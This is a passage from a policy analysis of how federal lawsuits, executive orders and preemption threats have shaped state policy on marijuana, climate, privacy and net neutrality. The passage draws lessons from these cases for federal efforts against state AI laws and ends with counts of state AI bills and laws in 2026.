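*Defiant Innovation* (Hannah and Mallinson, 2018) examined which states adopted medical marijuana laws between 1996 and 2014 and why, comparing the influence of political conditions with that of medical need, state finances and federal signals. Their summary of the study, *Uncooperative federal government has led to innovation on marijuana policy*, reports that states were more likely to adopt a law if they were more liberal, less religious and open to citizen initiatives, and if ideologically similar states had already done so. It says the federal position "had little effect on adoption," as did fiscal pressure and pressure from citizens. The study's abstract more cautiously describes the evidence on federal signals as mixed, but concludes that strong enough political support led states to adopt laws whatever the federal position.

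Those results count against the idea that threats stop legalization, but they are weaker evidence about whether threats discourage states in general. A change in federal policy reaches every state at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a national change in public opinion. Adoption is also too coarse a measure to show what happened in 2011. Washington had a medical marijuana law from 1998, so it counts as an adopter whether or not Gregoire signed the licensing sections. Delaware adopted its law in 2011, but no one could buy from a licensed center there until 2015. Federal threats could therefore have little effect on whether a state legalized marijuana but a large effect on how, and how soon, patients could get it.

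Neeley (2025), in *Influences on cannabis policy design and adaptation in the American states*, notes that researchers have paid more attention to how cannabis policies spread than to the mix of policies each state chooses. Mallinson and Hannah (2020), in *Policy and Political Learning*, found that states adopted one another's best practices, while conservative states repackaged the laws to suit their politics. Early laws were vague, and later ones controlled production and distribution much more closely. Mallinson and Hannah write that this happened partly "in the space created by federal inactivity." The federal government mostly let state programs run, so states could learn from them.

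### Federal policy in 2026

On December 18, 2025, a week after signing his order against state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to move marijuana to a less restrictive category. On April 23, 2026, the department moved marijuana sold under state medical licenses from Schedule I, which covers drugs with no accepted medical use, to Schedule III. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026) cites the "longstanding regulation of medical marijuana by state governments" as one reason for the change.

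Businesses must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to operate lawfully under the order. *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order builds state licensing into the federal registration system and exempts state medical licensees from the tax rule on deductions. In 2011, prosecutors warned state employees against issuing these licenses, which now help businesses get federal approval. On October 30, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that approvals had begun.

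Recreational marijuana remains illegal under federal law, although 24 states and the District of Columbia have removed some of their own bans on it. A federal appeals court refused to pause the Justice Department's order rescheduling medical marijuana while opponents challenge it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*. The DEA has also held a hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III. The parties filed their final briefs in early November and were waiting for the judge's decision, according to Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. Even if all marijuana moves to Schedule III, recreational sales will remain federally illegal.

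Federal approval has put a new kind of pressure on state programs. Marijuana businesses are suing over the restrictions that come with approval, and the DEA defended those restrictions in court on November 23. Schauer (2026), who heads the state regulators' association, wrote in *DEA Should Coordinate With State Officials* that states needed federal guidance early enough to change their laws and regulations. A state whose dispensaries want lawful status and lower taxes has good reason to rewrite its rules to suit the DEA, even though nobody has threatened its employees. This incentive is more like the proposed broadband condition on AI laws than the 2011 letters, and it may change more state rules than the letters did.

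## Climate: lawsuits and orders aimed at state energy policy

In climate policy, Trump's two administrations have sued states over steps the states had not yet taken and have opened antitrust inquiries into companies that cooperated with a state. States mostly went ahead anyway. Four adopted California's vehicle rules after the federal government had revoked much of California's permission to enforce them, and Hawaii sued oil companies the day after the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal government has done better when it had Congress's help or a strong statute to cite. Congress canceled California's newest vehicle rules in 2025, and in 2026 two judges ruled that New York could not bill oil companies for the costs of climate change.

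### The carmakers and the antitrust inquiry

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. Only California, which regulated car exhaust before Congress did, can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. Other states may then copy California's standards. In September 2019 the EPA revoked a waiver for the first time, withdrawing the part of a 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and sales quotas for electric cars.

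In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7 percent a year through 2026, while the Trump administration was proposing to freeze federal standards at their 2020 level. In late August, the Justice Department's antitrust division wrote to the four companies asking whether they had broken competition law by settling on a common standard. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, argued that a popular goal does not excuse collusion. John Elias, a career lawyer there, told a House committee in June 2020 that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

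The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. All four companies kept to the deal, Volvo joined them, and the five signed binding agreements with California that August. The inquiry may still have kept Mercedes-Benz out. The *New York Times* reported in August 2019 that the company was about to join, but it never did, though it may have had other reasons. A state with a strong legal case can do little for a company under federal investigation, because the company has to answer the federal lawyers itself.

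A similar Federal Trade Commission inquiry achieved more in 2025. Truck makers had promised California in 2023 that they would meet its emission standards even if a court struck the standards down. In August 2025 the commission closed its investigation of that deal after four of the companies and their trade association disowned it and promised not to make another like it. The same month the Justice Department joined the truck makers' lawsuit against California, much as it later joined the suit against Colorado's AI Act. By then the companies already wanted to leave the deal, and the inquiry gave them a reason to do so.

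AI developers could face the same choice. A developer that joined its competitors in promising a state to test its models in a certain way would be making the kind of commitment that drew both inquiries. Obeying a state statute independently is much safer because it involves no agreement with rivals.

### The states that copied California

The Justice Department also sued over California's carbon market, in which companies must hold a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit and can trade the permits. Since 2014, companies in California and Quebec have been able to use each other's permits. In October 2019 the department asked a federal court to break that link, arguing that a state may not make what amounts to a treaty with part of a foreign country. Judge William Shubb rejected that argument in March 2020 and, in July, a second argument that the link interfered with U.S. foreign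 policy. The Biden administration dropped the appeal. The suit did not deter every state from pursuing such links. Washington State passed its own carbon market law in May 2021 and told officials to look for links with other markets.

States responded similarly to the vehicle fight. Thirteen had adopted California's emission standards when it began, and none dropped them while the waiver was revoked. Within a week of the revocation, the governors of New Mexico and Minnesota announced that their states would adopt the standards too. Nevada's governor followed in June 2020, and Virginia's legislature voted for them in early 2021, bringing the total to 17.

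All four new states had Democratic governors, who risked little politically by opposing Trump. But none finished adopting the rules until after he left office, when the EPA was expected to restore the waiver, as it did in March 2022. The count is good evidence that the revocation did not deter states from starting, but weaker evidence that they would have finished under a hostile administration, because their rules would have had no force without the waiver.

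### What Congress did in 2025

California's next set of rules would have required every new car sold in the state to be a zero-emission vehicle or a plug-in hybrid by 2035. Eleven other states adopted them, and Biden's EPA granted the waiver in December 2024. Republicans in Congress then moved to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority of each chamber cancel a recent federal regulation. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver is not the kind of rule the act covers. The Senate voted to cancel the waiver anyway, 51 to 44, on May 22, 2025. Trump signed the resolution on June 12, along with two others that ended waivers for trucks, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

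The votes are harder to reverse than the 2019 revocation, which a new administration undid within three years by restoring the waiver. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. Unless the states win their suit, a future president who supports them cannot simply restore the waiver. The states that stopped enforcing the rules after June 2025 were complying with federal law, so their decision does not count as chill.

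Some governors eased enforcement earlier. Maryland's Wes Moore, a Democrat, postponed penalties under the car rules in April 2025, and Vermont's Phil Scott, a Republican, paused enforcement in mid-May, between the House and Senate votes. Scott cited a shortage of charging stations, and carmakers were saying they could not meet the first targets, so the approaching vote was probably only part of the reason.

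Congress cannot use the same shortcut against state AI laws. The shortcut worked by canceling a federal waiver that California needed, and no state needs a waiver to regulate AI. Overriding those laws would take an ordinary statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. In July 2025, the same senators rejected a ban on state AI laws almost unanimously.

### The energy order of April 2025

Trump signed an order against state energy laws on April 8, 2025, eight months before Executive Order 14365 on AI, and it reads like an early version of the AI order. In the Federal Register's *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach* (2025), Trump complains that state laws are "ideologically motivated" and project "the regulatory preferences of a few States into all States." He names New York, Vermont and California, as he later named Colorado. He tells the Attorney General to identify state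 laws that "are or may be unconstitutional, preempted by Federal law, or otherwise unenforceable," and to stop the enforcement of those the Attorney General finds illegal. The AI order uses nearly the same three grounds, but it also threatens grants and has the Commerce Department list the laws.

The energy order also covers lawsuits that states bring under ordinary tort law. The Justice Department acted on the order by suing four states within about three weeks. In the first year of the AI campaign, by contrast, the department's two known filings were both in cases that companies had started.

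| State | Target of the federal suit | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | A planned lawsuit against oil companies | Filed the lawsuit the next day | Federal suit dismissed, April 2026 |
| Michigan | A possible lawsuit against oil companies | Filed an antitrust suit in January 2026 | Federal suit dismissed, January 2026 |
| New York | Climate superfund law of 2024 | Defended the law | Law blocked, September 2026; state appealed |
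| Vermont | Climate superfund law of 2024 | Defended the law | Argued in March 2026; still undecided that September |

California's carbon market, which Trump called a set of "impossible caps," was not among the first targets. In September 2025 the legislature extended it to 2045.

### Lawsuits to stop lawsuits

Hawaii announced on Monday, April 28, 2025, that it would sue oil companies over climate change. The Justice Department sued the state on Wednesday, basing its complaint on a local television report that Hawaii was expected to file on Thursday. The department admitted that only Hawaii knew which legal theories its suit would use. Hawaii filed on Thursday.

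Almost a year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) ended the federal case. The judge held that the United States lacked standing because it could not show a concrete injury that the court could remedy. To find such an injury, the court would have had to guess what Hawaii would claim, assume that the state would win, guess how the oil companies would react, and assume that their reaction would harm federal interests. The department had also wrongly predicted that Hawaii would sue to regulate emissions, when the state's suit actually accused the companies of deceptive marketing.

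The judge offered the department a chance to amend its complaint, but it declined. She said its theory would let the federal government block any state lawsuit against a private company by alleging that the suit might interfere with the executive branch's goals. The department could not cite one case in which a federal court had stopped a state suit on those grounds. Afterward, the department said it was "exploring all options," according to Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration's Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit*.

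The Michigan suit failed for similar reasons. *Can the Administration Persuade States Not to Bring Climate Litigation* (Jaffe, 2026) notes that the judge began her opinion by observing that the department was worried about "unspecified claims" against "unspecified" companies at an "unspecified point in the future." She found the case was not ripe, meaning it had come too early for a court to decide. Even critics of climate lawsuits found the federal position hard to defend. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, said tort suits may be a bad way to deal with climate change but called the claim that federal law preempts them "simply false."

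Michigan acted more slowly than Hawaii. Its attorney general, Dana Nessel, began looking for outside lawyers in 2024 to bring a climate case, but the state did not file until January 23, 2026, nearly nine months after the federal suit. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Michigan*, the judge dismissed the federal suit the next day. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Court dismisses Trump admin. attack on Michigan's Big Oil lawsuit* (2026) describes the state's case as an antitrust suit in federal court that accuses four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring to block renewable energy. The federal suit may have led Michigan to delay its case or change its legal theory, but the state may equally have needed the time, since antitrust cases take long to prepare.

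On May 4, 2026, the Justice Department then sued Minnesota over a case the state had already filed against oil and gas companies, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). The court therefore does not have to guess what the state will claim. The suit may still fail, because the Hawaii judge also considered the lawsuit Hawaii had filed and found the alleged harm too speculative.

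These rulings suggest that a state AI bill is safe from a federal lawsuit while legislators are still debating it, because a court would have to guess what the bill will say and whether it will pass. The department can still write letters and make phone calls at that stage, and it can sue once the bill becomes law.

### The climate superfund laws in court

Vermont passed a law in May 2024 and New York passed one that December, both modeled on the federal Superfund program, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. New York planned to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases since 2000, including emissions from fuel they extracted or refined anywhere in the world. The companies would owe the money even if they had broken no law at the time.

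Business groups challenged Vermont's law in December 2024, and 22 Republican-led states and several industry plaintiffs sued New York in February 2025. The Justice Department filed its suits in May, so their first effect was to add a powerful plaintiff to litigation already under way.

On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes, an Obama appointee, ruled for the states and companies that had sued New York. According to *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*, a post on the law firm Pillsbury's Gravel2Gavel blog, she relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that had stopped New York City from suing oil companies over global emissions. Under that decision, the Clean Air Act replaced federal judge-made law on pollution that crosses state lines, so a state may address such pollution only as far as the act allows. The act lets a state regulate sources of pollution within its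 borders but not charge companies for emissions worldwide. She also held that New York had intruded on the federal government's control of foreign affairs by charging for emissions abroad, which the act does not cover.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for regulating them. Defenders of New York's law argued, much as states do about AI, that a government that declines to regulate emissions cannot claim that its regulations displace the states'. Sannes answered that Congress had let the EPA decide whether to regulate at all, so a decision not to regulate also displaced state law.

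The ruling does not carry over easily to AI, because it depends on the Clean Air Act and a long history of federal law about interstate pollution, and Congress has given no agency a similar power over AI developers. It would become a serious precedent against state AI laws only if Congress passed an AI statute that left the choice of rules to a federal agency.

The federal government won its own case on September 23. Judge Kevin Castel declared the law unconstitutional and permanently barred New York from enforcing it, Gravel2Gavel reported. The state appealed on October 23, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. Its process for billing companies was already on hold after the first ruling, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026).

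Sannes also allowed the companies to sue before New York had written its regulations or sent any bills. It was enough that the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against them. Companies can therefore get into court much earlier than the federal government could in Hawaii and Michigan. An AI developer could probably also sue this early over a new state law that clearly applies to it.

Vermont has kept its law but will collect money later than it first expected. In early 2025, Pillsbury's *Legal Challenges to Vermont's Climate Superfund Law* reported that the first demands for payment should go out by mid-2027. A later litigation tracker, *Pending Litigation*, gives a date of about July 2028, after a cost report due in January 2027 and a year of rulemaking. The delay might reflect caution about the lawsuits, or just the difficulty of calculating what decades of emissions have cost the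 state. A judge heard both Vermont cases on March 30, 2026.

The U.S. Supreme Court may settle much of this in *Suncor v. Boulder*, a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, to make oil companies pay for climate damage. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the justices asked tough questions about the suit's future at argument on October 5, 2026, and that the Trump administration urged them to end it. A decision should come by the summer of 2027. The Court also asked whether it has jurisdiction, so it could dispose of the case without deciding whether federal law blocks such claims.

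A private challenge to California's climate disclosure laws is closer to the dispute over AI safety disclosures. E&E News' *5 climate court battles to watch in 2026* reports that in November 2025 a federal appeals court suspended SB 261, which requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks. The court let SB 253, which requires large companies to report their emissions, go ahead. If the final rulings also treat predicted risks less favorably than reported figures, SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic dangers will be more open to legal challenge than its other disclosure requirements.

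### Superfund bills in other states

Two states passed climate superfund laws in the last eight months of 2024, and none has passed one since. The Conservation Law Foundation's *CLF, NOFA Will Defend Vermont Climate Superfund Law* counted at least 10 other states with pending bills in 2025. Gravel2Gavel counted 11 by September 1, 2026, and all had failed except New Jersey's, which had stalled. States Newsroom's *Judge blocks New York's 'climate Superfund' law as other states watch closely* (2026) counted at least 12 and found that none had advanced.

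| Type of bill | Other states that considered it | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay into a state climate fund | 11 | 0 |
| Study of what climate change costs the state | 3 | 2 (Maine, Maryland) |
| Private right to sue fossil fuel companies | 3 | 0 |
| Recovery of insurance losses from those companies | 3 | 0 |

Only the studies passed, and they require no one to pay. This looks like the dilution that the decision model predicts, since a study carries almost no legal risk. But Maryland legislators had already reduced their bill from a plan to charge fossil fuel companies to a study when their session ended on April 7, 2025, the day before Trump signed the energy order. Neither the order nor the federal lawsuits could have caused that change. The earlier private lawsuits could have, and so could the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill that oil companies oppose. Moore vetoed even the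 study, citing its cost, and the legislature overrode him that December.

States Newsroom cites experts who said some legislators were probably waiting to see how the New York and Vermont cases ended, but it quotes no legislator who said so. Cassidy DiPaola of Make Polluters Pay, which campaigns for the bills, said the industry wanted one ruling "to scare lawmakers across the country into backing down." Opponents gave other reasons for rejecting the laws. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, for example, accused liberal states of trying to balance their budgets at the expense of coal, oil and gas workers.

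As with Arizona's immigration law, a legislator who supported the idea lost little by waiting for a ruling. But the reason to wait depended more on whether there was a serious legal challenge than on who had brought it. Businesses and Republican-led states had brought such a challenge before the Justice Department sued, and they won the first judgment. The federal suits probably added little to the delay in other states, although the federal government won the first permanent injunction.

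Such bills also often fail at first. New York's did not pass on its first attempt, and bills in several other states had died before anyone sued. Showing whether the lawsuits slowed the laws' spread would require a comparison like Moehlecke's, with equally ambitious climate bills that nobody had challenged.

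## Data privacy: federal suits and the prospect of a preempting statute

Members of Congress proposed bills in 2022, 2024 and 2026 that would have replaced state consumer privacy laws, and none has passed. Over the same period, the number of states with a comprehensive privacy law rose from five to 24. Most of the newer laws are weaker than California's earlier one, but industry lobbying explains that better than fear of Congress does. The Justice Department's privacy lawsuits have concerned narrower subjects, such as phone records, driver's license data and voter lists. These suits delayed some states for years, including in cases the federal government later lost or dropped.

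### State investigations of phone companies

In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that phone companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Within a week, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed five carriers, according to Fox News' *Federal Gov't Sues New Jersey to Prevent Access to Phone Company Records*. Regulators in Connecticut, Maine, Missouri and Vermont also asked whether the companies had shared customer records.

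The Justice Department sued officials in all five states that year, arguing that the inquiries intruded on federal power over foreign affairs and threatened state secrets. *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the cases. Maine's utilities commission asked Verizon only to swear that seven statements were true, including its public denial that it had given customer records to the NSA. A federal judge blocked even that request in February 2007.

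Vermont's case "remained largely dormant" for about a year after the federal suit, without a judge having to step in. In July 2007 a federal judge in California, who had taken over all five cases, ruled that the inquiries neither conflicted with federal statutes nor interfered too much in foreign affairs. He postponed ruling on the state secrets argument. Vermont's regulators then resumed their inquiry, but the state later told the court that they had excluded any question about help given to the NSA. The federal suit therefore delayed the inquiry and led regulators to drop its original subject, although the government had lost most of its arguments.

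Congress then passed the statute the Justice Department had lacked. In the State of Maine's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2007), a witness asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to remove a clause that would end the state inquiries. Congress kept the clause, and from July 2008 no state had authority to investigate a company's alleged help to intelligence agencies. The next month, Vermont's public service department "reluctantly concluded" that it could not continue. In June 2009 the judge ended all five inquiries, including questions that did not mention the NSA, and nobody appealed, according to the digital rights group EFF.

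The judge reasoned that the clause did not commandeer the states because it prohibited them from acting instead of ordering them to act. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction nine years later in *Murphy v. NCAA*. Courts might still uphold the clause today as a protection for private companies, but its wording would be a poor model for a ban on state AI laws because it covers only what states may do.

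### California's net neutrality law

California's SB 822 is the clearest example of a federal suit holding up an enacted state rule for more than two years, though it is a communications law and has little to do with privacy. The FCC had repealed the federal net neutrality rules at the end of 2017 and declared that states could not replace them. Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 822, California's replacement, on September 30, 2018, and the Justice Department sued within hours, according to LexBlog. Four industry associations filed their own suit three days later.

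On October 26, before any hearing, California agreed not to enforce the law until 30 days after a ruling on any new request for an injunction (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Stipulation Regarding Temporary Stay of Litigation*, 2018). It also agreed never to penalize providers for their conduct in the meantime. In return, the federal government and the industry withdrew their pending requests for an injunction.

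California had a good legal reason to agree. Appeals court precedent required the trial judge to presume that the FCC's order was valid until another court ruled on it, and California and 21 other states were already challenging the order in Washington, D.C. The trial judge therefore could not consider the state's best defense, that the FCC had no power to override state laws, and might well have suspended SB 822 if California had kept fighting. The industry's suit made the same claim about the FCC order as the Justice Department's, so the state might have made this bargain even if the department had not sued.

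The Washington court struck down the FCC's general ban on state rules in October 2019, and the industry renewed its request for an injunction in 2020. The Justice Department, by then under Biden, dropped its suit on February 8, 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The trial judge refused the industry's request two weeks later, so the state's promise not to enforce SB 822 expired in late March. The law had been due to take effect on January 1, 2019, so the promise delayed enforcement by nearly 27 months. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) noted that no court had ever blocked the law.

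In January 2022, an appeals court sided with California over its net neutrality law. Judge Mary Schroeder held that a federal agency can override state rules only by using its own regulatory power (Communications Daily, *9th Circuit*, 2022). The FCC had classified broadband in a way that gave up its power to impose net neutrality rules, so it could not stop a state from imposing them. The industry dropped its suit that May (Symon, *Internet Service Providers Drop California Net Neutrality Lawsuit*, 2022). The law is still on the books, though California's 2026 broadband agreement has put its enforcement in doubt again.

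The FCC's order probably held back more states than the lawsuit did. Oregon, Vermont and Washington already had net neutrality rules when the Justice Department sued California, according to The Mercury News (2018). LexBlog reports that other states considered legislation but decided that federal law left them no room for meaningful action. The court later struck down the part of the order that seemed to leave them no room. Without being sued, those states had given up on rules they were probably free to adopt.

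The FCC could have a similar effect on AI if it issued the federal disclosure standard that Trump asked it to consider. Schroeder's reasoning would then help the states, because the FCC has weak authority over AI developers. States would also be in a better position than California was in 2018. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges in civil enforcement cases need not accept an agency's reading of a statute, so a state could probably contest the FCC's authority from the start.

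### Driver records and voter lists

New York's Green Light Law lets unauthorized immigrants get driver's licenses and restricts the state's motor vehicle department from sharing records with federal immigration agencies. The department must also tell unauthorized immigrants when a federal agency asks for their information. The Justice Department sued on February 12, 2025, arguing partly that a federal statute forbids states to withhold information about immigration status. A judge dismissed the case that December, writing that the possibility of upsetting "federal enforcement priorities" was not enough to preempt the law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*. Her reasoning closely matches the Supreme Court's in *Kansas v. Garcia*. New York kept its law throughout, and the federal appeal is pending.

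The dispute over voter lists involves far more states. Since May 2025 the Justice Department has asked at least 48 of them for their complete voter registration lists, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing, according to the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025). By November 10, 2026, judges had dismissed 28 of the 31 suits. Oklahoma settled, and the Hawaii and Idaho cases are on hold until an appeals court rules, according to *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* (Childers, 2026).

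Judges appointed by presidents of both parties rejected the department's claims. Republican presidents appointed 12 of the judges in the first 26 rulings, including eight appointed by Trump, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). The department first relied on laws that require states to keep accurate voter lists. After seven suits, it switched to a 1960 civil rights law that lets federal officials inspect voting records to protect people's right to vote. Judges held that this law covers the forms voters submit but not the lists states compile from them. An appeals court agreed in June in the Michigan case (Harding, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, 2026).

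These defeats did not stop other states from complying. At least 16 have handed over their complete lists, and the department sued only one of them, Oklahoma. The Justice Department said that Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee agreed on the day it announced four new suits against other places. All 16 states have Republican governors, so many of their officials probably shared the administration's aims and needed no threat. But Georgia, Idaho, New Hampshire, Utah and West Virginia also have Republican governors and refused, which suggests that the president's allies can resist when a demand touches their state's own elections.

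California could start enforcing its net neutrality law once the federal suit ended, but the 16 states that handed over their voter lists cannot take the data back. In October 2026 a judge struck down the Justice Department's policy of checking the lists against immigration databases, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). By then, the Brennan Center reports, the department was passing voter records to the Department of Homeland Security, which was trying to use them for immigration enforcement.

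| Target of the federal suits | What states did while the suits were pending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries into phone companies, five states, 2006 | Vermont paused, then narrowed its inquiry; a court blocked Maine's | Congress barred the inquiries in 2008 |
| California's net neutrality law, 2018 | Agreed not to enforce it | Federal suit dropped in 2021; law upheld on appeal in 2022 |
| New York's limits on driver data, 2025 | Kept the law | Dismissed; appeal pending |
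| Voter lists, 30 states and D.C., 2025–26 | Nearly all kept refusing | 28 dismissed, one settled, two on hold |

### Privacy laws and the bills to override them

A comprehensive privacy law gives people general rights over the data companies hold about them, such as rights to see it, delete it and stop its sale. California passed the first such state law in 2018, and its voters strengthened it in 2020. Businesses soon asked Congress for a national law that would override state laws.

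The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have displaced most state privacy laws, came closest to passing. It cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It was stricter than most state laws, since it limited the data that companies could collect and allowed some private lawsuits. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it protected people less than California's law, and the House never voted on it. The second attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, began as a draft by a senior Republican and a senior Democrat in April 2024, but a House committee canceled its vote that June. House Republicans began work on a third bill in 2025, and by spring 2026 the SECURE Data Act was before Congress, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026). In September, experts thought a federal privacy law was highly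 unlikely to pass that year (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026).

States kept passing laws in most of these years.

| Year | New comprehensive state laws | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (California) | No bill close to passing |
| 2019–20 | 0 | Rival Senate proposals |
| 2021 | 2 | No bill close to passing |
| 2022 | 2 | First bill clears a House committee in July |
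| 2023 | 8 | No bill close to passing |
| 2024 | 7 | Second bill drafted in April, stalls in June |
| 2025 | 0 | House Republicans work on a third bill |
| 2026 | 4 | SECURE Data Act |

The total of 24 matches the count by Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Some trackers list 23 because they leave out Florida, whose 2023 law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

### Whether the bills changed what states did

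Pending federal bills do not seem to have deterred the states. Minnesota and Rhode Island finished their privacy laws in 2024, after the second bill's draft had appeared, and Louisiana and Vermont finished theirs in 2026, when the SECURE Data Act was already before Congress. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Alabama and Oklahoma Introduce Virginia-Style Privacy Laws* notes that 2025 was the one recent year without a new law. Congress is an unlikely cause of that gap, since the next federal bill had not yet been written. More likely, the states most eager for a privacy law already had one.

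The decision model helps explain why the threat of a preempting statute is weak. The chance that Congress will override a law lowers its expected value, just as the risk of losing a federal lawsuit does. But the state pays no legal bills and risks no federal money when the threat comes from Congress, so the expected value stays positive unless an override is certain. The state also benefits from the law until Congress acts, which can take a long time. California's privacy law has been in force since January 2020, and Congress has never replaced the states' data breach laws either.

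The threat of preemption could also have led states to pass privacy laws sooner. The 2022 bill would have preserved some existing state provisions, including Illinois's law on biometric data and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. It would also have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law. A state could hope for similar treatment only if it already had a law.

The dates give this idea little support. States passed the most laws in 2023, after the first federal bill had died and before anyone had drafted the second. Several of the 2024 laws were already complete when the second draft came out. Most of the new laws were also weaker than the 2022 federal bill, so states had little reason to hurry to protect them from a stronger federal law. The surge in 2023 fits better with legislators concluding that Congress would not act.

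### Copies of Virginia's law

Virginia's 2021 law became the main model for other states. It lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill.

The four states that passed consumer privacy laws in 2026 generally followed Virginia's approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Oklahoma's law sets no new "high water mark," according to National Law Review's *Oklahoma's New Privacy Law Sweeps In* (2026). In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), privacy law scholar Daniel Solove finds more similarities than differences among the state laws.

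Two advocacy groups, EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, graded the texts of 19 state laws in 2025. Eight received an F and none an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). The grades reflect what the groups think a good law should contain, and a business lawyer would score the texts differently. But there is little doubt that the laws are similar, because law firms that advise companies describe the similarity in nearly the same terms as the advocacy groups.

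The federal bills probably did not cause this convergence. Virginia enacted its law more than a year before the first bill reached a committee vote. That bill was stricter than Virginia's law, so states that copied Virginia were not preparing for what Congress seemed likely to pass. Lobbying is the more likely cause of the weaker texts, even though they resemble dilution. Companies had a ready-made bill that they preferred and could offer to each legislature. The convergence also weakens the companies' argument for preemption, since Byte Back finds that the common model gives businesses "some predictability" across states.

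In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a much stricter bill that let people sue companies over some violations. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, objecting mainly to that right to sue, and urged legislators to copy Connecticut's law, which resembles Virginia's. He also wanted to wait for the courts to rule on a technology trade group's challenge to a California law protecting children online, because that law resembled part of Vermont's bill. That private lawsuit therefore did more to hold back the Vermont bill than the federal privacy bill then before Congress did.

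Some states have gone beyond the common model. Maryland's 2024 law bans the sale of sensitive data and limits what companies may collect. Perkins Coie also reports that Utah, Kentucky and Virginia itself amended their laws in 2026 to expand protections for specific types of data. A state can strengthen a weak law later, but not if Congress has already overridden it.

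## What happened to state AI bills and laws in 2026

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in any earlier year, but federal pressure changed what some states could pass. White House officials urged Republican politicians in at least six states to drop or weaken AI bills. Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee then dropped proposed rules for frontier developers, while Democratic-run Illinois passed a stricter version. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, but the state had begun to retreat from the law long before then.

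### More bills, fewer laws by July

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState, which tracks state legislation for clients, counted 1,208 AI bills and 145 new AI laws in 2025, up from 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, which represents start-ups. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that Republicans contributed to the increase.

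The number of new laws did not rise with the number of bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the midyear count from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The center uses its own definition of an AI law, so its figures can be compared with each other but not with MultiState's.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 635 | 1,208 | More than 1,500 |
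| Laws enacted by July 1 (NYU) | – | 121 | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by July 1 (NYU) | – | 39 | 29 |
| Laws enacted in the whole year (NYU) | – | 159 | – |

Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that passed AI laws. Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Texas and three other states were out of session, as in every even year, and ten more states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session in July. That leaves about seven states whose legislatures met and adjourned without passing an AI law. In all of 2025, only four states passed none.

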